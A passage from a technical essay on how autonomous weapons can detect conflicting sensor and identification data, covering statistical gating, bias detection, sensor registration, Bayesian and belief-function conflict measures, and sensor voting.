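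Because the common part cancels, two such tracks should lie closer together than their separate uncertainties suggest. A test that ignores this uses too large an S and misses real conflicts. In the running example, suppose the errors of the two tracks have a correlation of 0.5 in each direction. The variance of the difference then drops from 3,700 to 3,100 in range and from 13,600 to 7,600 across. For a gap of (170 m, 120 m), the independent formula gives a d² of 8.9, just below the 99% threshold, but the correct value is 11.2, which is above it. In the extreme case, the ship only sends back the weapon's own radar data, so S is zero and any gap would be a conflict.

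Designers often leave the correction out because of the extra computation, according to *Effect of cross-correlation on track-to-track fusion* (1994). This does little harm for some targets. *On BMD Target Tracking* (2014), on ballistic missile defence, treats the shared term as negligible for an object on a ballistic path because its motion is so predictable. The term matters more for a manoeuvring aircraft, whose motion is harder to predict.

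The receiving platform may also lack the full covariance matrix. The standard messages that AGARD's handbook describes had only two to four bits for track quality, or four to sixteen possible values. The receiver had to reconstruct the rest of the matrix from assumptions about the sender's radar and filter. A network that shares raw measurements, like the one Bath and colleagues describe, avoids much of this problem. Each ship can test a new measurement against its own prediction, and the random noise in that measurement is normally independent of the prediction's error.

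When the correlation is unknown, fusion software can use covariance intersection, a rule that combines tracks without assuming that they are independent. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations of drone tracking that the rule avoided overconfidence when errors were correlated, because it gives a cautious, often larger uncertainty. That caution is sensible for fusion, but in a conflict test it widens S and hides disagreements. A weapon may therefore need separate sets of uncertainties for aiming and for checking whether its sensors disagree.

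### Trackers that misstate their own errors

The test relies on the accuracy each tracker reports. If the real error of both tracks in the example were twice the reported error, d² would be four times too large on average, and noise would exceed the 99% threshold 32% of the time instead of 1%. If the real error were half the reported error, false alarms would almost vanish, but the threshold would be set for twice the real spread.

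Overconfident trackers are common, at least in driving research. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, compared tracking errors with stated uncertainties on nuScenes, the street-scene collection that Cao and colleagues also used. If the uncertainties were correct, 5% of errors would fall outside the 95% limit. The share was 24.6% for the best-calibrated tracker and between 94% and 98% for three trackers whose noise settings the researchers had optimised for tracking performance. One of those three had a slightly higher tracking score than the best-calibrated tracker. The score depended on the distance between estimated and true positions, so it did not directly reward accurate uncertainties. A team that picks its tracker by such a score could end up with a useless conflict test.

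Stated uncertainties can also be too large. *ModTrack* (2026), which describes a tracker that combines views from several sensors, found this on two datasets.

Checking a tracker against its own measurements does not reliably show when it understates its uncertainty. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulation of drone tracking with mobile-phone signals, the scaled squared gap between measurement and prediction averaged 0.55, against an expected 3, which suggested that the filter overstated its uncertainty. But the scaled squared error against the drone's true state averaged 23.29, against an expected 4, so the filter in fact greatly understated it. Adjusting the assumed measurement noise could not correct both mismatches, because the two-dimensional filter left out effects that mattered in three dimensions. The paper concludes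 that later stages should not use such a filter's uncertainty for gating or fusion. In combat only the first check is possible, because nobody knows the targets' true positions.

A filter can be well calibrated in a controlled setting. In *Schur-Neural KF* (2026), a filter with a learned correction kept 95.4% of healthy data within its 95% limit and 99.1% within its 99% limit across 1,500 simulated paths. But the correction was trained on data from the same simulation, and a weapon has to stay calibrated with aircraft, weather and jamming that its designers may never have recorded.

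Gating also distorts the average, because the tracker discards measurements far from its prediction and the ones that remain fit it too closely. According to Or's calculations, a 95% gate in two dimensions lowers the average d² of accepted measurements from 2 to 1.69. If two candidates pass the gate and the tracker takes the nearer one, the average drops to 0.91. In a simulated tracking run, software that adjusted its noise setting to restore the average to 2 settled on about 80% of the true noise variance, which made the tracker reject more valid measurements. Correcting for the gate brought the setting to within about 4% of the true value.

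### Turns, delays and mistaken pairings

A large d² can also come from a healthy sensor whose data are old. Uncertainty grows while a track waits. If the aircraft flies straight, the variance of its projected position after a delay Δt is

P + 2CΔt + VΔt²

where P is the variance of the position, V that of the velocity, and C the covariance between the two. In the Army network, a locally delivered track had a standard error of 100 metres. A remote track could take four seconds to arrive, and its error could reach 175 metres. A test that still used the 100-metre figure for it would raise many false alarms.

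The formula does not cover a turn that starts after the last measurement, or a wrong time stamp. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers the example's 200-metre range gap in 0.8 seconds, so a slow clock on the ship could explain the gap. Bar-Shalom notes in *Target Tracking and Data Fusion* that even a perfect measurement can lie far from the prediction during a manoeuvre. Widening S whenever an aircraft might turn would allow for this, but it would make the test least sensitive to errors in those tracks.

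Mistaken pairings are harder to separate from faults, because two aircraft 300 metres apart, each with one accurate track, produce the same difference as one aircraft with a track that is 300 metres wrong. The surrounding traffic helps to tell which is more likely. When aircraft are sparse and both sensors rarely miss one, a gap is unlikely to come from a second aircraft that only one sensor saw. Stone, Tran and Williams (2009), in *Improvement in Track-to-Track Association from using an Adaptive Threshold*, tested a rule that tolerates wider gaps in those conditions. In simulations with 40 targets, the rule paired tracks at least as well as any of the fixed thresholds they tried. Their simulated tracks had no bias, however, so the result applies to pairing mistakes but not to sensor faults.

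Comparing paths instead of single positions also helps, because two aircraft that cross are close together only once, while two tracks of one aircraft stay together. In simulations by Chong and Mori, comparing the tracks at the last two or three moments gave more correct pairings than comparing them at one moment, even when the one-moment test allowed for shared errors. Comparing them at the first and last of ten moments worked almost as well as using all ten. This would help a weapon on a narrow data link, since two well-spaced positions take far less capacity than a whole path. But a steady bias keeps the gap between two tracks constant, as a second aircraft in formation would.

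### How long a small bias takes to show

Averaging repeated looks reduces the noise but not a persistent bias. Suppose the ship's track has a bias of 60 metres across the line of sight, where the noise in the difference between reported positions has a standard deviation of 117 metres. In one look the bias is 0.5 standard deviations, which is too small to detect. Over 25 independent looks the noise in the average shrinks to 23 metres, so the bias is 2.6 standard deviations. That is roughly the 99% limit for a single quantity, so the test would catch the bias about half the time.

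This reasoning assumes the looks are independent, but each new track position is built on the previous one, so errors in successive positions are correlated. If neighbouring looks have a correlation of 0.8, 25 of them provide only as much information as about three independent ones, and the bias is 0.9 standard deviations. Averaging the gaps between raw measurements and the filter's predictions is better, because those gaps are independent over time if the filter's model is right.

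A fixed average also requires someone to choose the number of looks in advance. Gustafsson describes the basic trade-off: a longer window separates faults from noise more clearly but takes longer to fill with faulty data. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adjusts to the size of the fault. For a bias in one direction, a simple version is

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the latest difference divided by its standard deviation, and k is a small allowance, or drift. Noise pushes the sum g up about as often as down, and the allowance pulls it back towards zero. A bias larger than the allowance makes g climb. When g exceeds a threshold h, the test raises an alarm and resets g to zero. Gustafsson's version adds up squared residuals, so it does not depend on the direction of the fault.

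The table compares a CUSUM (k = 0.25, h = 8) with a single-look test in the same direction that has the same false-alarm rate. The figures come from a standard approximation that assumes independent looks and 117 metres of noise.

| Bias | Single-look test: average looks to alarm | CUSUM: average looks to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 740 |
| 60 m | 150 | 28 |
| 120 m | 41 | 11 |
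| 240 m | 6 | 5 |
| 350 m | 2 | 3 |

The CUSUM detects small biases several times faster than a single-look test but has no advantage for large ones, so a system should run both. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a similar pair, with a single-look gate for gross errors and a moving average for each sensor to expose slow degradation.

Even 28 looks may take too long. At one look a second, the approaching aircraft would cover 7 of its 20 kilometres before the alarm, and a weapon that detected it at 5 kilometres would have only 20 seconds in all. Faster sampling helps only if the noise in the extra looks is independent. It is therefore better to collect evidence of bias before the engagement, from all the aircraft that both sources have been tracking.

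### Aligning the sensors

That collection of evidence is also how engineers align sensors with each other, a process they call registration. The software takes aircraft that both sources can see and records the difference between their tracks. It then looks for the few corrections that would remove most of the differences at once. Each kind of misalignment leaves a different pattern:

- If one platform has its own position wrong, the tracks of all aircraft shift by the same distance in the same direction.
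- If a radar's north reference is wrong, the shift runs across the line of sight and grows with range.
- If a clock is wrong, each track shifts along the aircraft's own path, in proportion to its speed.

Telling these patterns apart requires several aircraft at different ranges and speeds, because all three errors can produce the same gap for a single aircraft.

Some error always remains. The Army network in the AGARD handbook allowed for a north-alignment error of 2 milliradians, or 60 metres at 30 kilometres. The chapter treats a 200-metre error in the relative position of two radars like 200 metres of real separation between two aircraft. In practice such errors can be far larger. A misaligned launcher contributed to an airliner being shot down in 2020.

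Alignment also depends on association, because the software estimates the bias from correctly paired tracks and can't reliably pair them without knowing the bias. If five aircraft fly one behind another, 500 metres apart, at 250 metres a second, a two-second error in the ship's clock can put each of its tracks 500 metres back, where the next aircraft should be. The software then finds four matching pairs, no bias, and one unmatched track at each end, and each matched pair puts the ship's identity label on the wrong aircraft. Stone and colleagues therefore say that bias and association generally have to be solved jointly. Papageorgiou and Holender (2011), in *Track-to-Track Association and Ambiguity Management in the Presence of Sensor Bias*, describe this as a popular approach for a pair of sensor systems. In the example, a joint solution would have to weigh a two-second clock error with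 five matches against no clock error with four.

Continuous alignment can hide a real fault. Suppose a failing bearing sensor makes the radar's track drift sideways by 1 metre a second, and each second the alignment software corrects 2% of the remaining difference. The difference levels off at about 50 metres, which is less than half a standard deviation of the noise. After ten minutes the radar is wrong by 600 metres, but a single-look test still finds nothing unusual. The effect on the target picture depends on which source the software treats as the reference. If it adjusts the radar to match the ship, the drift does little damage, but if it adjusts the ship's tracks to match the radar, it moves correct data to the wrong place and both sources show nearly the same wrong position.

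Adapting the noise settings can have a similar effect. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a filter that raises a camera's assumed error when its measurements start to fail the test in a storm, and lowers it again when the rain clears. The filter gives the camera less weight during the storm, which protects the estimate. But the higher assumed error also enlarges S for every comparison with the camera, so the alarms stop while the camera is still wrong.

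A monitor can then look for the fault in the software's corrections, because it no longer shows in the differences between sensors. At 20 kilometres, a shift of 600 metres corresponds to a bearing correction of 1.7 degrees. If the radar's error model allows for a misalignment of a twentieth of a degree, a correction 34 times as large is enough to raise an alarm. The software can also freeze its corrections during an engagement, or align each sensor to an outside reference, such as a friendly aircraft that reports its position from satellite navigation. Without such a reference, a large correction shows that two sources have drifted apart, but not which one moved.

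## Conflicting evidence about what the target is

The camera's image may match a friendly tanker while the ship's label for the same aircraft is "hostile". The distance test for positions does not apply here because these two answers are categories. Designers can still estimate how likely each source is to give its answer if the aircraft is friendly and if it is hostile.

### Bayesian identification

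NATO's standard for combining identification evidence, STANAG 4162, uses these two probabilities. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe a prototype that ran a draft of the standard in a German air-defence control centre, on both simulated and live data. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, sets out the process as the company Airbus extended it for ships and ground stations:

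1. The system attaches a source's report to a track.
2. It looks up how probable that report is for each kind of object the source can distinguish. These numbers form the source's likelihood vector.
3. It converts the vector into a common set of classes, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces. The conversion table can change with conditions, for example when a radar is being jammed.
4. It multiplies the vectors of all the sources, class by class.
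5. It multiplies the result by the prior, which is the share of each class expected in the area, and rescales the total to 1.
6. It uses a table of losses to calculate the expected cost of each possible label and recommends the cheapest.

Suppose the camera's report has a probability of 0.8 if the aircraft is friendly and 0.04 if it is hostile, which is 20-to-1 evidence for a friend. The ship's report has these probabilities reversed, so it is equally strong evidence for an enemy. Multiplying the two reports' probabilities gives 0.032 for both classes, so the result after rescaling is the prior. If 95% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, the system gives this one a 95% probability of being hostile, as it would if neither source had reported anything. If attacking a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the system recommends an attack whenever that probability exceeds 91%, so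 it would recommend attacking this aircraft despite strong evidence that it is a friend.

The 95% is correct if the probability tables are correct, because equally strong reports in opposite directions cancel. But the same tables imply that this pair of reports is rare. An aircraft of either class produces it only 3.2% of the time, compared with 64% for two correct reports. Such a rare pair is a reason to suspect the tables, the sensors or the assumption that both reports describe the same aircraft, but the final probability does not reflect this.

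A measure from Finn Jensen, a Danish researcher on Bayesian networks, recovers it. For two reports e1 and e2,

conflict = ln [P(e1) × P(e2) / P(e1, e2)]

The numerator is the probability the pair of reports would have if they were unrelated, and the denominator is the pair's probability under the model. Two working sensors observing the same aircraft should agree more often than unrelated ones, which makes the logarithm negative, so a positive value is a warning. With an even prior, each report in the example has a probability of 0.42 and the pair has a probability of 0.032, so the conflict is about 1.7. If both reports had favoured a friend, the conflict would be −0.6. A report that is equally likely for both classes gives zero, so a blind sensor causes no alarm.

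However, the measure depends on the prior. If 95% of aircraft are hostile, the conflict between the same two reports falls from 1.7 to 0.6, because the ship's report is then expected and most of the disagreement is between the camera's report and the prior. An alarm threshold that suits mixed traffic may therefore be too high for an area where nearly everything is hostile.

Bodenmüller's process runs its own conflict tests before the multiplication. For each pair of sources, the system raises an alarm if one vector makes a class very likely and the other makes it very unlikely, if the two vectors favour different classes, or if a statistical distance between them exceeds a threshold. The camera and the ship, at 95% to 5% and 5% to 95% after rescaling, would trigger the first two tests. A later test compares the combined evidence with the prior, but it would find no conflict in this example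 because the two reports have already cancelled each other out.

The system displays the results of these tests to an operator and leaves the fusion unchanged. Describing the earlier prototype, Stroscher and Schneider acknowledge that inconsistent indications of allegiance "may raise problems", which the system brings to the operator's attention "if desired". An autonomous weapon has no operator to read the display, so it will act on the 95% unless the alarm affects its decision to fire.

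Conflict can also disappear before the weapon receives the data. Tactical data links normally send only the final label, and Bodenmüller points out that the receiver cannot judge the evidence behind it. If the ship had two contradictory sources and a strong prior, it would send "hostile" with no sign of the contradiction. He prefers links that exchange likelihood vectors, so that the receiving weapon could run the conflict tests itself.

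### Belief functions and Zadeh's example

Bayesian identification needs a probability for every class, even where a source has no information. Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, allows part of a source's belief to stay uncommitted. Each source has a mass function, which divides a total mass of 1 among sets of answers. If the answers are friend (F) and hostile (H), the function can assign mass to F, to H, and to the set {F, H}, which means "one of the two, but no indication which".

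Suppose a camera assigns a mass of 0.7 to F and 0.3 to {F, H}. The belief in an answer is the mass that supports only that answer, here 0.7 for F and 0 for H. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not rule it out, here 1 for F and 0.3 for H. A blind camera assigns all its mass to {F, H}.

In *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, Peri (2001) explains why belief functions suit emitter sensors, which detect an aircraft's radar transmissions and look them up in a library. Several types of aircraft may carry the same radar. A Bayesian system would typically divide the probability evenly among those types, while a belief function assigns it to the set as a whole. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, Smets (1999) argues that belief functions are useful when some of the data for a probability analysis are missing, and that they reduce to ordinary probability when all the data are available.

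Peri's simulations of four target types suggest that the choice between Bayesian and belief-function theory matters less than the quality of the sensor model. The Bayesian classifier generally did better with one way of assigning belief masses. With another, the two classifiers did equally well when the sensor model matched the data, and the belief-function classifier did slightly better when the model didn't match.

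Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass of one with every mass of the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product is a contradiction. The sum of these contradictory products is κ (kappa):

κ = Σ m1(A) × m2(B), over all pairs of sets A and B that share no answer

The rule then removes κ and divides the remaining products by 1 − κ so that they add up to 1.

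An example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows the effect this division can have. Zadeh used two doctors, but the example works equally well with two sensors. One sensor assigns 0.9 to "missile" and 0.1 to "bird", and the other assigns 0.9 to "friendly aircraft" and 0.1 to "bird".

| | Friendly aircraft, 0.9 | Bird, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, 0.9 | 0.81, contradiction | 0.09, contradiction |
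| Bird, 0.1 | 0.09, contradiction | 0.01, bird |

κ is 0.99, and the only product left is 0.01 for "bird". Divided by 0.01, it becomes 1. The rule returns "bird" with certainty, although both sensors considered a bird unlikely.

One reply is that the problem comes from the zeros in the inputs. The first sensor gave "friendly aircraft" zero mass, which means it is impossible, and the second did the same for "missile". If both are right, the target can only be a bird, so the rule's logic is sound but the inputs are far too certain. Suppose each sensor instead gives 0.01 to the answer it had excluded and subtracts it from the answer it rated most likely. The result is then 36% bird, 32% missile and 32% friendly aircraft.

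I find that reply convincing as a defence of the rule, but it leaves engineers with a practical problem.

With 0.001 in place of 0.01, the result is 85% bird. The answer depends on whether a sensor makes a particular mistake once in a hundred times or once in a thousand, and measuring that takes thousands of labelled examples. However, κ stays at 0.97 or above in all three versions, so an alarm based on it would go off each time.

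In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) notes that Bayesian inference gives the same strange result, and instead attributes it to the assumption that the list of answers is complete. His method uses the transferable belief model, Smets's version of the theory. It skips the division and leaves κ on the empty set, which stands for "none of the listed answers". In the sensor example, that gives 0.01 to "bird" and 0.99 to "none of the listed answers".

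For a weapon, that reading may be right, for instance if the object is a decoy that nobody put on the list. But a broken sensor or two objects merged into one track would produce the same 0.99. The model's usual decision step also divides by 1 minus the mass on the empty set, which makes "bird" certain again. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, points out more generally that this step hides the conflict. The weapon would have to check the mass on the empty set before this step.

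Farrell's method also handles evidence that may belong to another track. When an enemy and a civilian aircraft cross and the system can no longer tell them apart, the method gives both tracks the same ambiguous identity. If later evidence shows that one is the civilian, the other must be the enemy. This avoids some false conflicts, in which a correct report contradicts a label that was swapped when the aircraft crossed.

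### Measuring the conflict

κ looks like a ready-made alarm, but it also responds to uncertainty within each source. Consider three pairs of sources:

- **(a)** Two cameras give the same answer, F 0.6 and H 0.4.
- **(b)** A camera puts 0.7 on F and the ship puts 0.7 on H, and each leaves 0.3 uncommitted.
- **(c)** A camera puts 0.7 on F and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, while the other source is blind and leaves everything uncommitted.

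Only (b) is a conflict between sources, yet κ is 0.48 for (a), 0.49 for (b) and 0 for (c), so it is almost the same for two identical answers as for two opposed ones. Martin calls a source's conflict with itself auto-conflict, and it grows each time the same answer is combined again. If a camera gives the answer in (a) ten times and the system combines all ten, the mass on the empty set reaches 0.994.

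A common alternative is the Jousselme distance, which treats the two mass functions as vectors:

d = √[½ (m1 − m2)ᵀ D (m1 − m2)]

The matrix D measures the overlap between each pair of sets as the number of answers they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance is 0 for (a) and 0.7 for (b), as it should be, but about 0.49 for (c). A sensor that cannot see the target would therefore trigger the alarm by itself, which is a serious defect for a weapon whose cameras are often in that position.

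The distance can also be too small. *A correlation coefficient of belief functions* (Jiang, 2016) gives an example in which one source divides its mass evenly between two answers and the other between two different answers. The sources contradict each other completely, but the distance is only 0.71. With three answers each, it falls to 0.58. Jiang proposes a measure based on correlation that gives 1 in both cases. In (c), this measure still gives a conflict of 0.27 for a blind sensor.

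Martin lists five axioms for a conflict measure. It should never be negative, never exceed 1, and not depend on the order of the sources. It should be zero for identical mass functions. Finally, it should be zero if, and only if, one mass function is included in the other. His measure multiplies the Jousselme distance by a factor for the lack of inclusion:

conflict = (1 − δ) × d

Here δ is the degree of inclusion, which has a strict and a light version. Both use only the sets to which the sources assign some mass. The strict version takes all pairs made of one set from each source, and is the share of pairs in which the first source's set lies inside the second's. The light version is the share of one source's sets that lie inside at least one of the other's. Each version is calculated in both directions, and δ is the larger result.

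The strict version gives 0, 0.35 and 0 for the three cases, which is the right pattern. The light version gives 0 for all three, including (b), because every set lies inside {F, H} and any amount of uncommitted mass therefore makes the other source fully included. Sensible designers nearly always leave some mass uncommitted, so the light version would hardly ever raise an alarm.

The strict version has problems too. It counts sets regardless of their mass. If one source puts all its mass on F and the other puts all its mass on H, the conflict is 1, but if each leaves just 1% uncommitted, the conflict drops to 0.495. The strict version also cannot satisfy two of Martin's axioms at once. The mass function in (a) is not strictly included in itself, so the inclusion axiom requires its conflict with itself to be above zero, while the axiom on identical functions requires it to be zero.

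Liu's (2006) test, which Jiang describes, uses κ and the largest difference between the sources' betting probabilities. Betting probabilities come from dividing uncommitted mass evenly among the answers it covers. Two sources are in conflict only if both numbers exceed a threshold. The betting probabilities are identical in (a) and κ is zero in (c), so only (b) can raise an alarm. It does so with a threshold of 0.3 but not with 0.5. Jiang objects that later steps, such as weighting the sources, often need a single number, but a weapon that only has to decide whether to hold fire doesn't need one.

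Destercke and Burger reject the idea that identical sources never conflict. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (Klein, 2018) summarises their requirements for a measure of conflict. Two of these are that making a source less precise must not increase the conflict, and that the conflict between a source and total ignorance must equal the source's own inconsistency. One measure that meets the requirements, which Klein calls strong conflict, is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any single answer after the sources are combined without dividing by 1 − κ. It is 0.64 for (a), 0.70 for (b) and 0 for (c).

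The high value for (a) makes sense as a measure of whether any answer has enough support to justify firing, but it is misleading as a sign that a source has failed, because two cameras that are both unsure may be working perfectly.

Jensen's measure can be included in the comparison because Peri reports that ratios of plausibilities equal ratios of likelihoods. Jensen's measure also gives the right pattern when plausibilities are used as the likelihoods and the prior is even.

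| Measure | (a) Identical | (b) Opposed | (c) One blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Jousselme distance | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Correlation-based | 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Inclusion-based, strict | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Inclusion-based, light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting difference, for use with κ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Strong conflict | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Jensen's measure | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0 |

Martin writes that the field has no consensus on how to measure conflict. For a weapon, Liu's test and Jensen's measure seem the safest of those discussed, since neither indicates conflict just because a sensor is blind or uncertain. Liu's test needs a well-chosen threshold, and Jensen's measure needs a prior that fits the local traffic.

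### Discounting and redistribution

A system that finds a conflict still needs a combined answer. One method, discounting, weakens a source before fusion by multiplying its masses by a reliability α between 0 and 1 and moving the rest to the set of all answers. In Zadeh's example, an α of 0.9 for both sensors changes the result from certainty that the target is a bird to 41% missile, 41% friendly aircraft and 13% bird, with 5% uncommitted.

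Engineers can estimate α from tests in which the true identities are known. Without such tests, Martin suggests calculating it from the source's conflict with the others:

α = (1 − conflict^λ)^(1/λ)

where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With λ = 2 and the Jousselme distance as the measure, both sources in (b) get an α of 0.71, and their masses of 0.7 fall to 0.5. Two sources always get the same discount from this formula, even if only one of them is wrong. With more sources, the one that differs from the rest gets the largest discount, which is harmful if it is the only correct one.

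Discounting also makes conflict harder to detect. In (b) it lowers κ from 0.49 to 0.25, just as a larger assumed error hides a conflict over position. The system should therefore measure conflict before discounting.

Another method changes the combination rule to reassign the contradictory mass. Ronald Yager's rule moves all of it to total ignorance. Proportional redistribution returns each contradictory product to the two answers that caused it, in proportion to their masses. In Zadeh's example, the 0.09 from "missile" and "bird" splits into 0.081 for the missile and 0.009 for the bird.

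| Rule | Missile | Friendly aircraft | Bird | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Transferable belief model, before the decision | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on "none of these" |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 uncommitted |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 | 0 |

Each rule assumes a different cause for the conflict. Martin connects Dempster's rule with reliable, independent sources, the transferable belief model with an incomplete list of answers, and Yager's rule with ignorant sources. He advises choosing the rule whose assumptions fit the application. But when a weapon first detects a contradiction, the cause is usually unknown and cannot be determined from κ.

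The even split from redistribution is nearly the same as the output of a single blurry camera that could not tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Yager's result is similarly ambiguous, because it looks like the output of two blind sensors. A system that uses either rule has to store the conflict separately.

*Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) tested redistribution in simulations of air defence. The possible labels were friend, hostile, neutral, assumed friend, suspect and unknown. In the first experiments, one emitter sensor always put 0.7 of its mass on the true label and 0.3 on "unknown". A second sensor was right in 80% of its reports, and in the other 20% it put most of its mass on the wrong side.

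Dempster's rule performed poorly. All the labels in this model, including "unknown", exclude each other, so a single wrong report that gives "friend" a zero removes that label permanently. If the reports contradict each other completely, the rule divides by zero and gives no result. The redistribution rules recovered from wrong reports. When errors occurred at random times, the simplest rule misidentified the aircraft at three points, and two others at one. The best versions, which combined both sensors' reports and the stored result in one step, made no such mistakes and recovered fastest.

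Pietkiewicz then paired an emitter sensor with a radar that included IFF. With large errors in the emitter reports, no rule identified the aircraft correctly at every moment in two of the three scenarios. Pietkiewicz also set the mass that a label needed to win separately for each scenario, from 0.35 to 0.5 in these harder tests, but a weapon would need one threshold that works before the scenario is known.

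The simulated IFF radar also gave stronger evidence than a real one would. The simulation set the radar's masses from each aircraft's true allegiance, so for a hostile aircraft it put at least 96% of the mass on "hostile" or "suspect". A real interrogator would receive only silence, which is much weaker evidence. The results therefore show that redistribution can tolerate temporary errors in one sensor when another is reliable, but not how it would perform with the ambiguity of real IFF.

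### A test on a robot

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency*, tested whether conflict reveals a wrong picture when the machine doesn't know the true one. They drove a robot with sonar and a laser scanner six metres down each of three hallways five times. The sensors worked within their specifications, but the surroundings could still cause false readings. Smooth walls can deflect sonar pulses, and a laser passes through clean glass, such as the large windows in one hallway.

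The researchers analysed the sonar and laser data separately, so 15 drives gave 30 runs. They built a map from each run, with cells about 10 centimetres wide. Every reading added mass to "occupied" or "empty" in the cells it covered, and a cell accumulated conflict when readings contradicted each other. They compared the map with a hand-made correct one at ten points along each run, for 300 comparisons.

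They tried 11 indicators of conflict at various thresholds, 355 settings in all. The best indicator counted sudden contradictions. It added one to a cell's count whenever the cell already had at least 50% of its mass on "occupied" or "empty" and a single reading raised the conflict by at least 10%. At its best threshold, it flagged none of the accurate maps and missed 7% of the inaccurate ones. Its score had a correlation of 0.77 with the map's total error.

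The summed conflict had a correlation of about −0.47 with the map's error, so maps with more conflict tended to be more accurate. Adjusting for how often each sensor updated the map only raised the correlation to −0.35 at best. In an earlier study with sonar alone, the same group had found a correlation of 0.92 for the simple sum. A measure that rises with error for one type of sensor can therefore fall with error when the data come from two types.

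The results for the best indicator are probably optimistic. Carlson and Murphy chose its threshold after seeing the results, and its average correlation over all 20 thresholds was only 0.33. The 0.77 correlation was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the 355 settings. Another indicator, which looked for large connected areas of conflict, reached 0.68 and remained significant after that correction. A fairer test would choose the threshold using some hallways and measure the error rates on others.

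Each map in the experiment came from one sensor, so the conflict was between that sensor's own readings from different positions, unlike the conflict between a camera and a ship. A weapon could use the same idea to check a target's identity. An aircraft does not change from an airliner into a fighter as it turns and climbs, so a camera whose label keeps changing with the angle is probably unreliable. A decoy that looks like a fighter from every angle would cause no such conflict. Carlson and Murphy warn that any method based on inconsistency may fail when the sources produce wrong information under the same conditions.

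## Voting among sensors and finding the faulty one

A weapon that finds a contradiction between its sources can hold fire, or it can identify the faulty source, ignore it and carry on with the others. Holding fire requires only detection, or knowing that some source is wrong, while carrying on also requires isolation, or knowing which one. If two radars put an aircraft at 1,000 and 1,060 metres, at least one has a fault, but the two readings alone don't show which. A third radar that reads 1,004 metres makes the 1,060 suspect. *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor* (Ray, Geiger and colleagues, 1983) likewise puts the minimum at two sensors for detecting a fault in a single quantity and three for reliably isolating it.

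When one sensor disagrees with the others, voting treats its reading as suspect. All such voting assumes that one sensor is more likely to fail alone than two are to fail in the same way.

### Majorities and middle values

For labels such as "friend" and "hostile", the simplest rule is to accept the majority label. If three independent sources each mislabel 10% of aircraft, the majority label is wrong for 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

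Numerical readings almost never match exactly, so engineers often take the median, a method called middle-value selection. For readings of 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 metres, the median is 1,004 and the average is about 1,021. With three sources, a single faulty one cannot move the median outside the range of the two sound ones, however large its error. The method also works for labels that have a natural order. Ralston's five labels run from hostile to friend, so the median of "hostile", "unknown evaluated" and "friend" is "unknown evaluated".

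The median of three sensors is unreliable after a second fault, so designers often add a check that blocks any input too far from the last selected value. NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of failures in redundant systems, explains how this check can cause problems when several computers each run their own selector. Suppose three healthy radars read 1,000, about 1,019 and 1,038 metres, and the limit is 20 metres. One computer samples the middle radar at 1,017 and blocks the high reading, which is 21 metres away. Another samples it a moment later at 1,021 and blocks the low one. The two computers now use different sets of radars, and can continue to do so although nothing has failed.

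### Sources that send different reports to different receivers

Voting between platforms is also difficult because a faulty source may send different reports to different receivers. Suppose a ship's faulty data link sends "hostile" to weapon A and "friend" to weapon B. When A queries B for the ship's report, B returns "friend". A would receive the same response if the ship had sent "hostile" to both weapons and B were faulty, so A can't determine whether to ignore the ship or B.

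In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty members that may send different values to different recipients. Tolerating one such member therefore takes a group of four, for example a ship and three weapons. Each weapon sends the value it received from the ship to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the ship is sound, at most one weapon passes on a wrong value, and the majority is right. If the ship is faulty, all three weapons hold the same three values and reach the same result. That result may still be wrong, because the method only guarantees that the sound members use the same value.

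The 3f + 1 requirement applies when several machines have to agree. A single weapon that reads its own sensors needs only 2f + 1 of them for a correct majority. Lamport and colleagues also showed that the 3f + 1 requirement disappears if nobody can forge signatures, because A could then check the ship's signature on the message B received. Traditional agreement methods also require several rounds of exchange before each action, which Loveless, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe as slow.

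A fault of this kind stopped a Space Shuttle countdown on 13 May 2008. During fuelling, one of the four flight computers disagreed with the other three. A second computer disagreed three seconds later, and the remaining two disagreed with each other during troubleshooting. All four were working correctly, but according to NASA, a cracked diode in a unit that fed them data was shortening some of the signal's bits, and each computer's receiver lost different ones. Four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, and their software had rules for this class of failure, but the designers had got those rules wrong.

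### The parity method

The parity method extends these comparisons to any number of sensors, including sensors that measure different things. It starts from a model of the measurements:

y = Hx + noise + fault

Here y is a column of n measurements, x is a column of the m unknown true quantities, and H is a matrix that converts the true quantities into what each sensor should read. The designer chooses a matrix V for which VH = 0 and calculates

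p = Vy = V(noise + fault)

The true quantities drop out, so p, the parity vector, responds only to noise and faults. It has n − m independent components.

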